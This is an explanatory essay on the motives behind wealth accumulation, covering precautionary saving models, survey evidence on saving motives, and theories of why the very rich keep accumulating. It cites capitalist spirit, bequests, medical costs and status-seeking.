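This is strong evidence against the idea that modern small families maximise fitness, at least over a century in one country. A defender of the snowballing game could reply that Sweden had no famine or invasion in those years, and that wealth protects a family line mainly in rare disasters. Sweden's welfare state may also have protected poor families from dangers that would have ended their lines elsewhere. However, an advantage that shrinks with each generation isn't snowballing, and little of it would be left if a disaster came many generations later.

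### How old could a desire for wealth be?

The Swedish result would be expected if selection had made people want social position for its own sake, since they would keep pursuing it after it stopped bringing them more descendants. But parents who had learned from their neighbours to value education and good jobs would behave the same way. None of these studies measured how much anyone wanted wealth, or whether children inherit the desire. Among the Kipsigis, men with more land could have more children even if every man wanted land equally, or wanted it only to marry.

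An inborn desire specifically for storable wealth would also have had little time to evolve. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, or roughly 400 generations, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate that most of the world's people have farmed for only two or three thousand years. Selection can change some traits in that time, as when the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among herding peoples after they domesticated cattle. A desire for status, however, could be far older than farming, because foragers seem to have gained about as much from status as farmers did.

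It is therefore more likely that people inherited older desires, for food, safety, respect and their children's success, and learned to want wealth where it helped satisfy those desires. This would fit the behaviour of the Hadza, who readily swapped a new possession in remote camps but tended to keep it in camps near the tourist market. The same inherited desire for respect could also lead people to accumulate things in one society and give them away in another, depending on what their neighbours admired.

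## How much do people save against risk?

People also save on purpose, whatever desires they inherited, and economists have worked out how much someone who cares only about consumption should save. The standard theory, the life-cycle model, starts with a person who faces no risk. Suppose a woman earns 60,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for 20 years without an income. She earns no interest on her savings and values every year equally. She does best to spend the same amount each year, because extra spending is worth more in a lean year than in a comfortable one. She therefore spends 40,000 a year, saves 20,000 a year while she works, holds 800,000 when she retires and has nothing left when she dies.

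A woman whose future is entirely certain may still save twenty years' worth of spending for retirement. Whether she is saving for safety depends partly on how the term is defined, because she is protecting herself against a shortage whose date and size she already knows. Economists reserve the term precautionary saving for the extra saving people do because their future income or needs are uncertain. By most estimates, it makes up a much smaller part of household wealth than saving for old age.

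### Prudence

To see what risk adds, suppose a person has an income of 100 now and 100 later, again with no interest or impatience. If the later income is certain, the person saves nothing. Now suppose it is either 50 or 150 with equal chances, so the average is still 100. If the satisfaction from consuming $c$ is $\ln c$, one extra unit of consumption adds about $1/c$ to satisfaction, which economists call marginal utility.

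With no saving, an extra unit is worth 0.0100 now. Later it is worth 0.0200 if income turns out to be 50 and 0.0067 if it turns out to be 150, which averages 0.0133. It therefore pays to move some consumption to later, and it goes on paying until the saving $s$ makes the two sides equal:

$$\frac{1}{100-s} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{50+s}+\frac{1}{150+s}\right)$$

This simplifies to $s^2 + 100s - 1250 = 0$, so the person saves about 11.2, consumes 88.8 now, and will consume either 61.2 or 161.2 later.

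Risk aversion, which means preferring a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, isn't enough to explain this saving. Someone whose satisfaction is $c - c^2/400$ dislikes the gamble almost as much as the first person does, and would accept a certain later income of 88.2 in its place, compared with 86.6 for the first person. But their marginal utility, $1 - c/200$, falls in a straight line as consumption rises. It is 0.75 at an income of 50 and 0.25 at 150, which averages 0.5, the same as at 100. Moving consumption to later therefore gains this person nothing, so they don't save, even though they would pay for insurance.

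The first person has what the economist Miles Kimball called prudence. Their marginal utility rises faster and faster as consumption falls, so the bad outcome raises the value of savings by more than the good outcome lowers it. In calculus, risk aversion requires the second derivative of utility to be negative, while prudence requires the third to be positive. For small risks in this two-period setting, the best amount to save is roughly

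$$s \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{4}\left(-\frac{u'''}{u''}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of later income and the term in brackets is Kimball's measure of prudence. Since variance grows with the square of the spread, partial insurance has a large effect. If a policy narrowed the gamble to 75 or 125, the first person would save only 3.0 instead of 11.2. If later income could be 0 or 200, they would save 36.6.

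### A buffer with a target

People face risks every year and tend to be impatient, preferring to spend now rather than later. In the 1990s Christopher Carroll and Angus Deaton built models with both features, known as buffer-stock models. If their income were certain, the impatient people in these models would hold little or no wealth. Because it is uncertain, they save when their wealth is low, since a bad year would force painful cuts in spending. The same bad year would hardly hurt them when their wealth is high, so they spend more freely. Prudence and impatience balance in between, at a target ratio of wealth to income.

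A household that earns $40,000 a year and aims to save three months' income will want to hold $10,000. If a roof repair costs $4,000, the household saves until it has replaced the money. If it inherits $20,000, it gradually spends most of the inheritance. Willow tits in the hoarding model similarly stored only enough to bring their winter food up to a fixed total. A household's target is a ratio of savings to income, though, so if its income doubles, it will want to hold twice as much without being any more worried.

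In this model, people save only for safety, and only up to a point. The model also fits ordinary households quite well. An influential life-cycle model with realistic risks had predicted more wealth than the median American household held. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) reports that assuming slightly more impatience and some income growth corrects this, but that even very patient consumers in such models accumulate far less wealth than the richest 1 percent.

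### A common reason for saving, but small sums

When surveys ask people why they save, emergencies usually come first. *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive* (Kennickell and Lusardi, 2005) reports that over 36 percent of participants gave this kind of answer in the 1995 Survey of Consumer Finances, a large American survey that the Federal Reserve runs every three years. It cites similar results from the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Statista's *Drivers for saving among families in the United States* (2023) reports that the most common reason in the 2022 survey was liquidity, meaning ready access to money. Only 1.5 percent of families had no particular reason. This suggests that few people knowingly accumulate money for no purpose, though someone who simply likes having money could easily give liquidity as the reason.

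How often people name a motive for saving is a poor guide to how much they save for it. *Why Do Europeans Save?* (Horioka and Ventura, 2025) estimates both from a European Central Bank survey of 20 countries, with a main sample of 27,681 households interviewed in 2017. For each motive, Horioka and Ventura compared the financial wealth, relative to income, of households that named it with that of otherwise similar households that didn't. They then multiplied the difference by the proportion of households naming the motive, and scaled the results for all eleven motives to add up to 100 percent.

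| Motive | Households naming it | Estimated share of financial wealth | Share in the less wealthy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected events | 62.5% | 7.9% | 32.9% |
| Old age | 48.1% | 50.3% | 36.8% |
| Travel and holidays | 26.1% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Supporting children and grandchildren | 24.9% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Bequests | 12.7% | 11.2% | 4.5% |

Households that named unexpected events as a reason to save had only about 5 percent more financial wealth relative to income than those that didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Households that named old age had about 50 percent more. These figures compare different people, so they don't prove that naming a motive made anyone save. The estimates by age are also erratic. Among people aged 65 or older, the estimated share for unexpected events was minus 10 percent in 2014, which makes no sense for a share, and plus 14 percent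 in 2017. The survey covered motives only for households that had saved during the past year, so it leaves out many of the people with no buffer.

Precaution looks more important if you measure new saving instead of wealth. Horioka and Ventura attribute 30.4 percent of the growth in financial assets between 2014 and 2017 to precaution, almost as much as the 31.5 percent for retirement. They explain that people have to save more per year to reach a target with a short horizon. People also spend and rebuild their emergency funds, while a pension fund can grow untouched for decades.

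Kennickell and Lusardi took a more direct route. The American survey asked people how much their family needed in savings for emergencies and other unexpected things. This avoids having to guess which assets count as a buffer, and it catches worries about illness or a broken car as well as lost income. The researchers combined the 1995 and 1998 surveys and split most of the sample into three groups:

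| Household | Median desired buffer (1995 dollars) | Mean | Median as a share of a normal year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, aged 25 to 61, no business | $5,000 | $11,000 | 10% |
| Aged 62 or older, no business | $7,600 | $29,000 | 35% |
| Business owners | $10,000 | $33,000 | 16% |

The typical worker wanted about five weeks' income in reserve. The desired buffers added up to 8 percent of American households' net worth, or about 20 percent of their financial assets. Very few people wanted no buffer, which is evidence that prudence is widespread and that the straight-line marginal utility in the example above fits very few people.

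The answers also fit the buffer-stock model's predictions. Workers wanted a larger buffer if they lived in states with more unemployment, couldn't predict next year's income, faced greater health risks or were less certain how long they would live. The answers hardly changed between 1995 and 1998, although rising share and house prices made households much richer.

The question may still have led people to think of expenses like a broken boiler and forget ones like ten years in a nursing home, in which case 8 percent is too low. The question also asked about need, so some people may have ignored what they could afford.

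The 8 percent figure understates the share of wealth that most households hold as a buffer, because wealthy households own so much of the total. Suppose nine households each have 50,000 and want a buffer of 5,000, while a tenth has 2 million and wants 30,000. Their buffers add up to about 3 percent of all the wealth, but each of the nine wants to hold 10 percent of its own wealth as a buffer. In the European results, precaution likewise accounts for about a third of financial wealth in the less wealthy half of households. Safety in this narrow sense explains a fair amount of what ordinary households hold, but little of total wealth. If safety also includes saving for old age, it accounts for 58 percent of European households' financial wealth.

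### Who takes the safe jobs?

Stated motives can be wrong, so economists also look at what people do. The obvious test is whether people in risky jobs hold more wealth than people in safe ones. Jonathan Skinner tried this in 1988 and found no sign that American households in riskier occupations saved more.

However, people partly choose how much risk to take. For example, a cautious person might have savings of 10,000 in a safe job and 20,000 in a risky one, while a bold person might have 2,000 in a safe job and 8,000 in a risky one. If the cautious people take the safe jobs and the bold people take the risky ones, a researcher will find savings of 10,000 in the safe jobs and 8,000 in the risky ones. Risk will seem to reduce saving, even though each person would save more in a risky job than in a safe one.

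German reunification in 1990 gave Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) a way to deal with this problem. East Germans had chosen their occupations under communism, and the change of economic system then altered the income risks of those occupations. A cautious East German could therefore end up with a risky income she had not chosen. This made reunification a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

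Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found that cautious people select low-risk occupations to an economically important extent. Studies that ignore this self-selection can seriously underestimate the precautionary motive. It also reduces total precautionary wealth, because the people who would save most against risk choose jobs with less of it. For example, a civil servant with a secure post may care more about safety than a self-employed builder and still have less in the bank.

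*The Response of Household Saving to the Large Shock of German Reunification* (Fuchs-Schündeln, 2008) found that East Germans saved a larger share of their income than West Germans in the 1990s. The gap was wider for people born earlier, and it shrank over time for every birth cohort. We would expect this if East Germans had too little wealth for their new circumstances and were catching up, since the oldest had the least time to do so. Saving for retirement could explain part of this even without risk, but the paper's life-cycle model reproduced the whole pattern only when it included precautionary saving.

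### When the state takes over the risk

Public insurance offers another test, because it reduces risk without changing people's characters. Horioka and Ventura looked for its effects across Europe. In countries with relatively generous public pensions, the estimated share of financial wealth held for old age was 39.3 percent, against 50.3 percent in the full sample. The share of people saving for retirement was almost the same as elsewhere (47.2 percent against 48.1), so the difference came from how much they had saved. Precautionary saving also made up a much smaller share of wealth where governments paid for more of people's health care.

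Both results are in the direction we would expect if people save for safety, but the evidence is fairly weak. Countries with generous pensions also differ from others in taxes, housing and much else, and the comparison is between countries at one time, not before and after a reform. The health care result has a further problem, because the effect of the precautionary motive on wealth was too small to measure reliably even in the full sample.

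### Why estimates run from almost nothing to half

Economists have produced an awkwardly wide range of answers to the question of how much wealth is precautionary. Kennickell and Lusardi review most of them:

| Method | Estimated precautionary share |
|---|---|
| Simulating households that face income risk | About half of household wealth in one calculation |
| Relating wealth to people's own estimates of their income risk | 2 to 8 percent |
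| Relating wealth to how much incomes varied in the past | Up to 50 percent for the median household |
| The same method, treating business owners separately | 10 percent |
| Asking people how much they need for emergencies | 8 percent of net worth |

The fall from 50 to 10 percent comes from *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners* (Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues, 2005). A woman who owns a restaurant has an unpredictable income and a lot of wealth, both because of the restaurant, but she might own it even if her income were perfectly steady. When a study mixes business owners like her with ordinary employees, it finds that wealth rises with risk and attributes to precaution wealth that has other causes. This error seems to be a large part of why the highest estimates are so high.

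Other problems push estimates down. In a recession, people in insecure jobs are the most likely to lose them and live off their savings. A survey taken just afterwards will find them with little wealth because they have spent their buffer. Many studies also analyse the logarithm of wealth, which excludes households with zero or negative wealth, about 9 percent of American households in 1998. People with risky incomes also tend to avoid shares, so people with safe incomes grew richer faster during the stock market boom of the 1990s, for reasons unrelated to how much either group saved.

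Beyond these errors, the methods don't all measure the same thing. A man with 200,000 in a pension fund may want only 5,000 more for emergencies, because he knows he could draw on the fund if things got bad enough. By his own account, his precautionary wealth is 5,000. It can also be defined as the amount by which his wealth would fall if all risk disappeared, which could be more or less than 5,000, depending on how far he had built up the pension with disasters in mind. Money left to children raises the same difficulty. In the American survey, older people who hoped to leave a bequest said they needed larger emergency funds, presumably so that a long illness wouldn't use up the inheritance.

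A liking for wealth itself would make it even harder to measure how much people save against risk. *The spirit of capitalism, precautionary savings, and consumption* (2009) shows in a theoretical model that such a liking may make precautionary saving less important. One likely reason is that people who save because they enjoy being rich already hold more than enough to get through a bad year.

The better-controlled estimates for whole populations suggest that households hold roughly a tenth of their wealth as a reserve against uncertainty. That figure is probably somewhat low, because cautious people avoid risky work and respondents may not think of rare disasters when answering the survey question. But only a very large correction would bring it back up to half.

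### Living without a buffer

Many people who face serious risks have almost nothing saved. In an October 2025 household survey reported in the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 55 percent of American adults had enough savings to cover three months of expenses. The figure was 75 percent for those with family incomes of at least $100,000 and 21 percent for those with less than $25,000. The Federal Reserve also found that 63 percent of adults would pay an unexpected $400 bill entirely with cash or its equivalent.

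Some of the other 37 percent have $400 but would rather borrow, and others own things they could sell or borrow against. When an earlier survey produced the same figure, Axios' *The golden age of liquidity comes to an end* (2023) warned against the common mistake of assuming that this whole group couldn't find the money. Among the workers whom Kennickell and Lusardi studied, 48 percent had less in financial assets than they thought they needed for emergencies, but only 17 percent had a total net worth below that amount. A house is hard to use as an emergency fund, though, and a bank may be least willing to lend against it when the owner has just lost a job.

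The simplest explanation for why many families lack a savings buffer is that they can't spare the money. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median income rose by 7 percent after inflation, yet a growing minority of families showed signs of financial stress. Some families without a buffer had one until recently but spent it on an emergency.

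Impatience also affects how much people save. In the buffer-stock simulations, impatient consumers hold fairly little wealth until about age 50, even though they fully understand the risks, because they expect to earn more later and don't want to give up much now. People also differ in how far they plan ahead, and Americans with a regular saving plan wanted larger buffers than those without one.

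Family and friends can replace savings, as hxaro partners did for the Ju/'hoansi, and so can a credit card if the emergency is small. Welfare programmes can replace savings too, but they can also discourage saving. Many are means-tested (paid only to people with little income and wealth), so anyone who saves may lose the benefit.

The earlier example, in which a person's later income is either 50 or 150, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the state promises to top up anyone whose income and savings together come to less than 55. If the person's income turns out to be 50, the first 5 units saved only replace money the state would have paid. Saving more would still help, but not enough to justify consuming less now. The person's best choice is now to save nothing instead of 11.2, although the guarantee is only 5 units above the lowest possible income.

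Glenn Hubbard, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes argued in the 1990s that this is why many Americans with low lifetime incomes hold so little. Consistent with this, Kennickell and Lusardi found that people who hadn't finished high school wanted only small buffers at every age. But their wages were also lower, so a small buffer may have been all they thought they could ever save.

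## Why do the richest people keep accumulating?

The richest people hold far more than any emergency fund could require. Carroll's example is Bill Gates, whose wealth the press put at $40 billion in the late 1990s. At a return of 10 percent a year, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day just to stop getting richer. Buying houses and paintings wouldn't have helped much, because they are wealth too. Ordinary risks can't explain why anyone keeps a fortune that large, so the very rich are a good group to study for motives other than safety.

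### More than retirement and risk can explain

Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes built a life-cycle model that predicted too much wealth for the median household and far too little for the richest. Carroll found that these errors cancelled out, so the model's total for the whole country was about right. Even with all impatience removed, the model still predicted too little wealth for the richest households.

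Rich people's behavior after retirement also fits the model badly. People who save only for their own spending should aim to die with nothing left. An annuity, which pays an income until death, would let them do this without running out of money. Carroll counted state pensions and home equity as annuities, and found that households over 65 held about 55 percent of their wealth in this form on average, while the richest 1 percent held only 10 percent. However, a state pension is bound to be a small share of a large fortune, and people have sensible reasons to avoid annuities. Their buyers tend to expect long lives, which raises the price, and owners can't cash them in to pay for an expensive operation.

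But if people can't or won't buy annuities, the model predicts that even rich and patient people will be running down their wealth fairly quickly by about age 80. In four American surveys between 1983 and 1995, the rapid growth in the average wealth of the top 1 percent ended at around age 65, but their wealth didn't noticeably fall.

### The capitalist spirit

Carroll concludes that rich people either value wealth for itself or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or status, that has the same effect on their behaviour. He calls this the "capitalist spirit" model, after Max Weber, though the name fits only loosely. Weber described a duty to increase one's capital, which he called "absolutely irrational" from the standpoint of a person's own happiness (quoted in Francis 2007, *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit*). Economists instead put wealth in the utility function, which means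 they assume that people get satisfaction from holding it, apart from anything it buys.

In Carroll's worked case, a person has lifetime wealth $w$, spends $c$ of it and still holds $w - c$ at the end. The total satisfaction is

$$-\frac{1}{c} + \ln(w - c + 1)$$

The first term rises towards zero as spending increases. If the person spends one small unit more, they gain $1/c^2$ from spending it and lose $1/(w - c + 1)$ from no longer holding it. The best choice makes these equal:

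$$\frac{1}{c^2} = \frac{1}{w - c + 1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c^2 + c = w + 1$$

A person with less than 1 unit can't reach this point. With half a unit, for example, the last bit spent is worth 4 and the first bit held would be worth only 1, so they spend everything.

| Lifetime wealth | Spends | Holds | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
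| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

Everybody in the table has the same tastes. Carroll thinks this is true of real people too, and that most of us would behave like the rich if we had their money. If he is right, a liking for wealth could be universal even though most people never have enough money to act on it.

The reverse may also be true, with people who especially like wealth being more likely to get rich. In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues followed Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019. About a quarter of the richest 0.1 percent had started out, on average, owing more than they owned, and then saved an exceptionally large share of their high earnings. They may have saved so much because they earned so much, but they may also have cared more about wealth than other people did from the start.

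People in the model don't have to be very greedy to keep accumulating. In the example, the value of extra spending falls with the square of spending, while the value of extra wealth falls only in proportion to wealth, so even a weak liking for wealth eventually outweighs the desire to spend more. Ma and Toda (2025), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, prove more generally that if the value of extra wealth falls more slowly than the value of extra spending, the share that people spend shrinks towards zero as they get richer. If it falls at the same rate or faster, even a strong liking for wealth won't keep the very rich saving at high rates.

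In the model Ma and Toda fitted to data, a household near the top that is ten times as rich as another spends only about 2.6 times as much. The model's households at the threshold of the top 5 percent save 18 percent of their income, compared with 28 percent at the top 1 percent and 53 percent at the top 0.1 percent. Real saving rates may be higher. Ma, Song and Toda (2025), in *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics*, cite an estimate that the saving rate of the richest 1 percent of Americans has risen from about 43 percent of disposable income to over 54 percent since the 1980s.

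In economic models, a liking for wealth doesn't always produce large fortunes. Luo and Young (2004), in *The Wealth Distribution and the Demand for Status*, modeled an economy in which people value wealth for the status it gives. Because people dislike risking their status, those with little wealth try harder to keep what they have, and fortunes become more equal. Giving status a small weight reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth by 43 percent, though partly because Luo and Young also made people less patient to keep total wealth realistic. Treating status as a luxury weakened this effect but still didn't make wealth more unequal than it would be if nobody cared about status. Francis, who added the satisfaction from wealth to that from consumption instead of multiplying them, got a concentration of wealth like that of the United States. The result depends heavily on the form of the equation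 for people's satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly.

### Medical bills

The cost of care in old age is probably the best safety-based explanation, because it can be very large and rises with age and income. De Nardi, French and Jones (2009), in *Why do the Elderly Save?*, estimated its effect on single retired Americans. A 95-year-old in the top fifth by income could expect to pay $15,800 a year out of pocket, compared with $1,700 in the bottom fifth. Between the ages of 74 and 84, median wealth in the top fifth fell from $170,000 to $130,000. Their model predicts that it would have fallen to $60,000 without medical bills.

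Much of comfortable retirees' apparent reluctance to spend may therefore be a sensible precaution. But these retirees were not very rich. Median wealth in the top fifth never exceeded $200,000, and the researchers say they had too few "super-rich" people to measure the bequest motive precisely. Someone with $170 million has far less reason to fear a yearly bill of $15,800 than someone with $170,000.

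Medical costs look less important for total wealth once the model includes couples, who hold more of it. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, find that 53 percent of retired households save more for medical costs than for bequests. These households have relatively little wealth, though. The model predicts these falls in average wealth:

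| What the model removes | Fall in average wealth |
|---|---|
| Medical costs | 3.1% |
| The wish to leave bequests | 14.8% |
| Both | 42.5% |

Removing both medical costs and the desire to leave an inheritance reduces savings by much more than the two separate effects added together, because the same money can serve both purposes. A widow who stopped caring about her heirs would still save for a nursing home, and if nursing homes became free, she would still save for her heirs. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the wealthiest couples in the study would hold only 5 percent less at 84 if they had no medical costs to save for.

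### Saving for heirs

Rich people rarely say that bequests are their main reason to save, although these estimates suggest they are. In the 1992 Survey of Consumer Finances, which included 652 households from the richest 1 percent, only 2 percent of that group called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save, and only 4 percent put it among their top five. Carroll also describes a focus group in which eight wealthy people talked about saving for three hours without mentioning bequests as a reason. A group of eight is weak evidence, and bequests may matter more to people than they admit.

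People without children provide a more informative test. If the rich save for their children, those who have none should spend more freely in old age. In the 1992 and 1995 surveys, 23 percent of wealthy elderly people with children said they had spent more than their income that year, but essentially none of those without children did. Some parents may have counted gifts to their children as spending. The childless group was also tiny, since only about one in ten elderly couples had no children, and Carroll couldn't reliably trace how its wealth changed with age.

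Larger samples give similar results. Carroll calculated from tax records that childless Americans who died in 1982 leaving taxable estates had almost exactly the same average wealth as those with children. De Nardi and colleagues found no significant difference in how wealth changed over time between older households with and without children.

This makes it doubtful that the "bequest motive" in such models is mainly about children. Childless people may want to leave money to nieces or charities, but they may also just like having it. In one common model, people can die at any time and enjoy the thought of leaving money behind. Ma and Toda prove that this model is mathematically identical to one in which people like holding wealth. An economist who estimates a strong bequest motive from what old people own may therefore be measuring how much old people like holding wealth.

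### High returns

Some people might get richer without especially wanting to, because their businesses gain value faster than they can comfortably spend it. Hubmer and colleagues broke down the wealth gap between the richest 0.1 percent of Norwegian households and the median household at ages 45 to 64. Higher saving rates accounted for 36 percent of the gap, inheritances for 31 percent, higher returns for 28 percent and higher labour income for 5 percent. These figures don't explain why people kept the money.

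In a standard model where satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, a very rich person spends a fixed share of their wealth each year, whatever return they earn. Under common assumptions about patience, that share is 4 percent. If they own a company that returns 10 percent a year, their fortune grows by about 6 percent a year, even though they don't value wealth for its own sake. But in this model someone with $40 billion would also spend $1.6 billion a year, so high returns explain growing fortunes better than they explain low spending.

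In *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020), Ma and Toda show that standard preferences can lead the rich to save nearly everything under some conditions. They cite an argument that realistic economies are unlikely to meet those conditions. Their own model includes business owners with high but risky returns. Near the top, people with ten times as much wealth are about 800 times rarer in the version without a liking for wealth, but only about 25 times rarer in the version with it, as in real data. However, Ma and Toda chose the interest rate to make the second version match the data, so the comparison unfairly favors it.

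### Gains left unsold

Much of the saving of the rich comes from keeping assets as they rise in price. Norway taxes wealth, so its government records what every household owns. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2025) used these records for 2006 to 2015 to measure saving in two ways in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*. When they left out changes in asset prices, the typical household outside the poorest quarter saved about 7 percent of its income, almost regardless of its wealth. When they counted price gains as both income and saving, the rate rose to about 50 percent for the richest 1 percent.

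For example, suppose two people each earn $100,000 and put aside $7,000. One owns nothing else, while the other has $2 million in property that rises in value by 5 percent. If the second person doesn't sell, they have saved $107,000 out of an income of $200,000, or 54 percent, without being any thriftier than the first.

Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding" and show that it doesn't require a special liking for wealth. If a flat doubles in price because interest rates have fallen, while its rent stays the same, the owner is richer on paper but receives no more money each year. Spending the gain would mean having less rent later. In their theory, people with ordinary preferences save the same share of income at every level of wealth, as long as wages and the income from assets grow at the same rate.

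This seriously challenges the capitalist spirit as an account of most wealthy households. It is less convincing for the very richest, because the results for the top 1 percent depend on how the profits that companies keep are counted. Leaving out price gains, their average saving rate is about 20 percent if all of these profits count as the owners' saving, but about minus 10 percent if only those of unlisted companies they own directly do. The simple models also assume that households live forever, so they can't explain why a childless 90-year-old would hold on to everything. Fagereng and colleagues accept that a liking for wealth or a bequest motive may also be at work, perhaps offset by something else.

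Taxes also give people a reason not to sell shares, and for an owner who would owe tax on the sale, that reason alone may be enough. In *The distribution of capital gains in the United States*, Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025) find that the richest 1 percent receive 45.3 percent of American capital gains. People sell so little of what has gained value that the effective tax rate on these gains is only 5 percent.

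### Why greed, power and rank fit the same equation

Suppose that a miser and a politician each have 109 units of wealth. The miser enjoys looking at the balance, while the politician values money only for the influence it brings. The value of that influence happens to grow with wealth exactly as the miser's pleasure does, so both spend 10 and keep 99. An economist who saw only their accounts couldn't tell them apart, or distinguish either from someone who wanted the highest rank or planned to endow a university.

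Carroll accepts this and considers it a strength, because economists can use the model to predict saving without first settling what rich people want. But it also means that the model's fit to the data is not evidence that rich people value wealth as an end in itself. Carroll quotes the economist Joan Robinson's complaint that utility theory is circular, since one can explain any behaviour by assuming that people like it. He therefore turns to what rich people have said about themselves. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away his surplus would mean giving away control. These remarks suggest that motives differ between people, but Carroll picked them as illustrations, and rich people may prefer to call themselves players of a game rather than misers.

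Rich people could also keep accumulating because their attitude to risk might change, even if they don't want wealth for its own sake, power or rank. In a theory by Ma and colleagues, the value of extra spending falls more slowly for less cautious people as their spending rises. A rich person who might become less cautious next year therefore has a reason to save most of their money, because they would get more out of spending it then. Ordinary precaution weakens as people get richer, but this reason to save doesn't, and in the theory it drives the share of wealth they spend towards zero. The theory shows that this could happen, but it doesn't show that rich people actually think this way.

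To tell whether rich people want wealth, power or rank, researchers need cases in which a person could keep one while losing another. A founder who gives away most of her shares but keeps the votes evidently cares about control. If a crash halved every fortune, people who cared only about rank would lose nothing they valued. One person's motives can also change. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie promised himself that he would retire once he reached a certain level of wealth, but he carried on after reaching it. He gave away more than 90 percent of his fortune before he died, which is hard to explain if he simply loved having it.

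## Do people accumulate to outrank others?

Giving a fortune away makes more sense if Carnegie wanted other people's regard. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen argued that this regard is the main motive for accumulation, and that the conventional explanation, consumption, is far too narrow. Once a community judges its members by their property, he argued, people need about as much as their peers to keep their self-respect, and find it "extremely gratifying to possess something more than others". The pleasure fades as they get used to their new wealth, so they want more.

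Veblen combined two ideas here, that people get used to what they have and that they compare themselves with others. Only the comparison is about status, and either can happen without the other. A hermit who quickly got used to each new comfort might want more for ever without comparing himself with anyone, while someone who never got used to anything could still feel poor when a richer neighbour moved in.

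### Why a contest for rank has no shared stopping point

Economists call a good positional if its value to the owner depends on how it compares with what others have. A full granary is mostly not positional, but being the richest family in the village is entirely so. If every family in the village doubles its herd, all of them are better protected against drought, but none rises in rank.

No amount of wealth would satisfy everyone, because a family that rises in rank pushes another down. Each family stops accumulating when one more cow would take more effort than the extra rank is worth, but that point depends on where its rivals stop.

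In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income. Far fewer would give up holiday time to have more of it than other people. The choices were hypothetical, though, so respondents gave up nothing by their answers. Some may also have wanted to earn more than others because it would help them outbid others for the best houses and schools, rather than for the rank itself.

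### Saving for a better match

*Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, working paper 1991, journal version 1992) builds a theory on that kind of reasoning. Nobody openly auctions spouses or a respectful audience, so something else has to determine who gets them, and the paper treats status as the ranking that does. People in the model don't enjoy rank in itself, but they care whom their sons marry. Everyone agrees on which women are the most desirable, and each woman accepts the richest man who proposes. Parents therefore have two reasons to leave money to a son, since he can spend it and it improves his match.

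A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the result. Suppose all families start equally rich. Saving $x$ units more than a family would otherwise choose costs it $x^2/100$ in satisfaction. Matches run evenly from $j=0$, the least desired, to $j=1$, the most desired, and a match is worth $4j$. Any family could copy any other, so they must all end up equally satisfied. The cost of the extra saving therefore has to cancel the value of the match:

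$$\frac{x^2}{100} = 4j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = 20\sqrt{j}$$

The family with the least desired match saves nothing extra, the one in the middle saves about 14 units more than usual, and the one with the most desired match saves 20 more. The average increase is 13.3 units, yet every family is only as satisfied as the one with the least desired match. If they had saved as usual and drawn lots for the matches, each could have expected a gain of 2.

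When families start with unequal wealth, the contest makes nearly all of them save more, but Cole and colleagues prove that none ever overtakes another. Other things being equal, the contest is fiercer where wealth is spread more evenly, because a slightly larger bequest moves a son ahead of more rivals.

People with the same tastes would save less under a different norm. If sons inherit their father's rank, and a family that marries outside its rank permanently loses its standing, parents save only what they would save if matches were fixed in advance. This norm can break down if a low-ranked family is rich enough to tempt a high-ranked bride. Still, the example shows that a universal interest in good marriages need not lead to universal accumulation.

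### Showing wealth and holding it

The women in this model know how rich each man is. Real people often have to guess, and one way to impress them is to spend. Suppose a household earns 100 and would save 20 if nobody were watching. If the neighbours judge it by its car, it may spend another 10 and save only 10. If they know how much land everyone owns, it may save 30 to buy a field. The desire for rank can therefore lower or raise saving, so a household's saving rate alone is not evidence for or against a status motive.

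The clearest evidence that people pay for visible rank comes from Indonesia. *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a bank whose platinum credit card normally required an income of about $35,500 a year, near the top of the country's income distribution. In the experiment, which reached 835 people, the bank phoned holders of its gold card and offered them all of the platinum card's benefits for an extra $26 a year. It offered some of them the benefits on a platinum card and others the same benefits on a new gold card. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0 percent accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered the gold one. Callers described people in a third group as top customers, and 23 percent of that group accepted the platinum card.

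Customers who turned down the gold version rarely doubted that the benefits were the same. But the callers also told the platinum group that everybody would notice the new card, so the sales pitch may have created some of the demand. A rough calculation valued the card's status at $15.50 a year. That is not much for these customers, although a credit card gives its owner few chances to show off.

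In a second experiment, which avoided the problem of the pitch, the bank offered existing platinum customers a more exclusive "diamond" card with the same functions. Of those told that people with lower incomes could now get a platinum card, 41 percent accepted, compared with 22 percent of those who weren't told. The sample was only 93 people, but the diamond card's design can't explain the difference, because both groups received the same offer.

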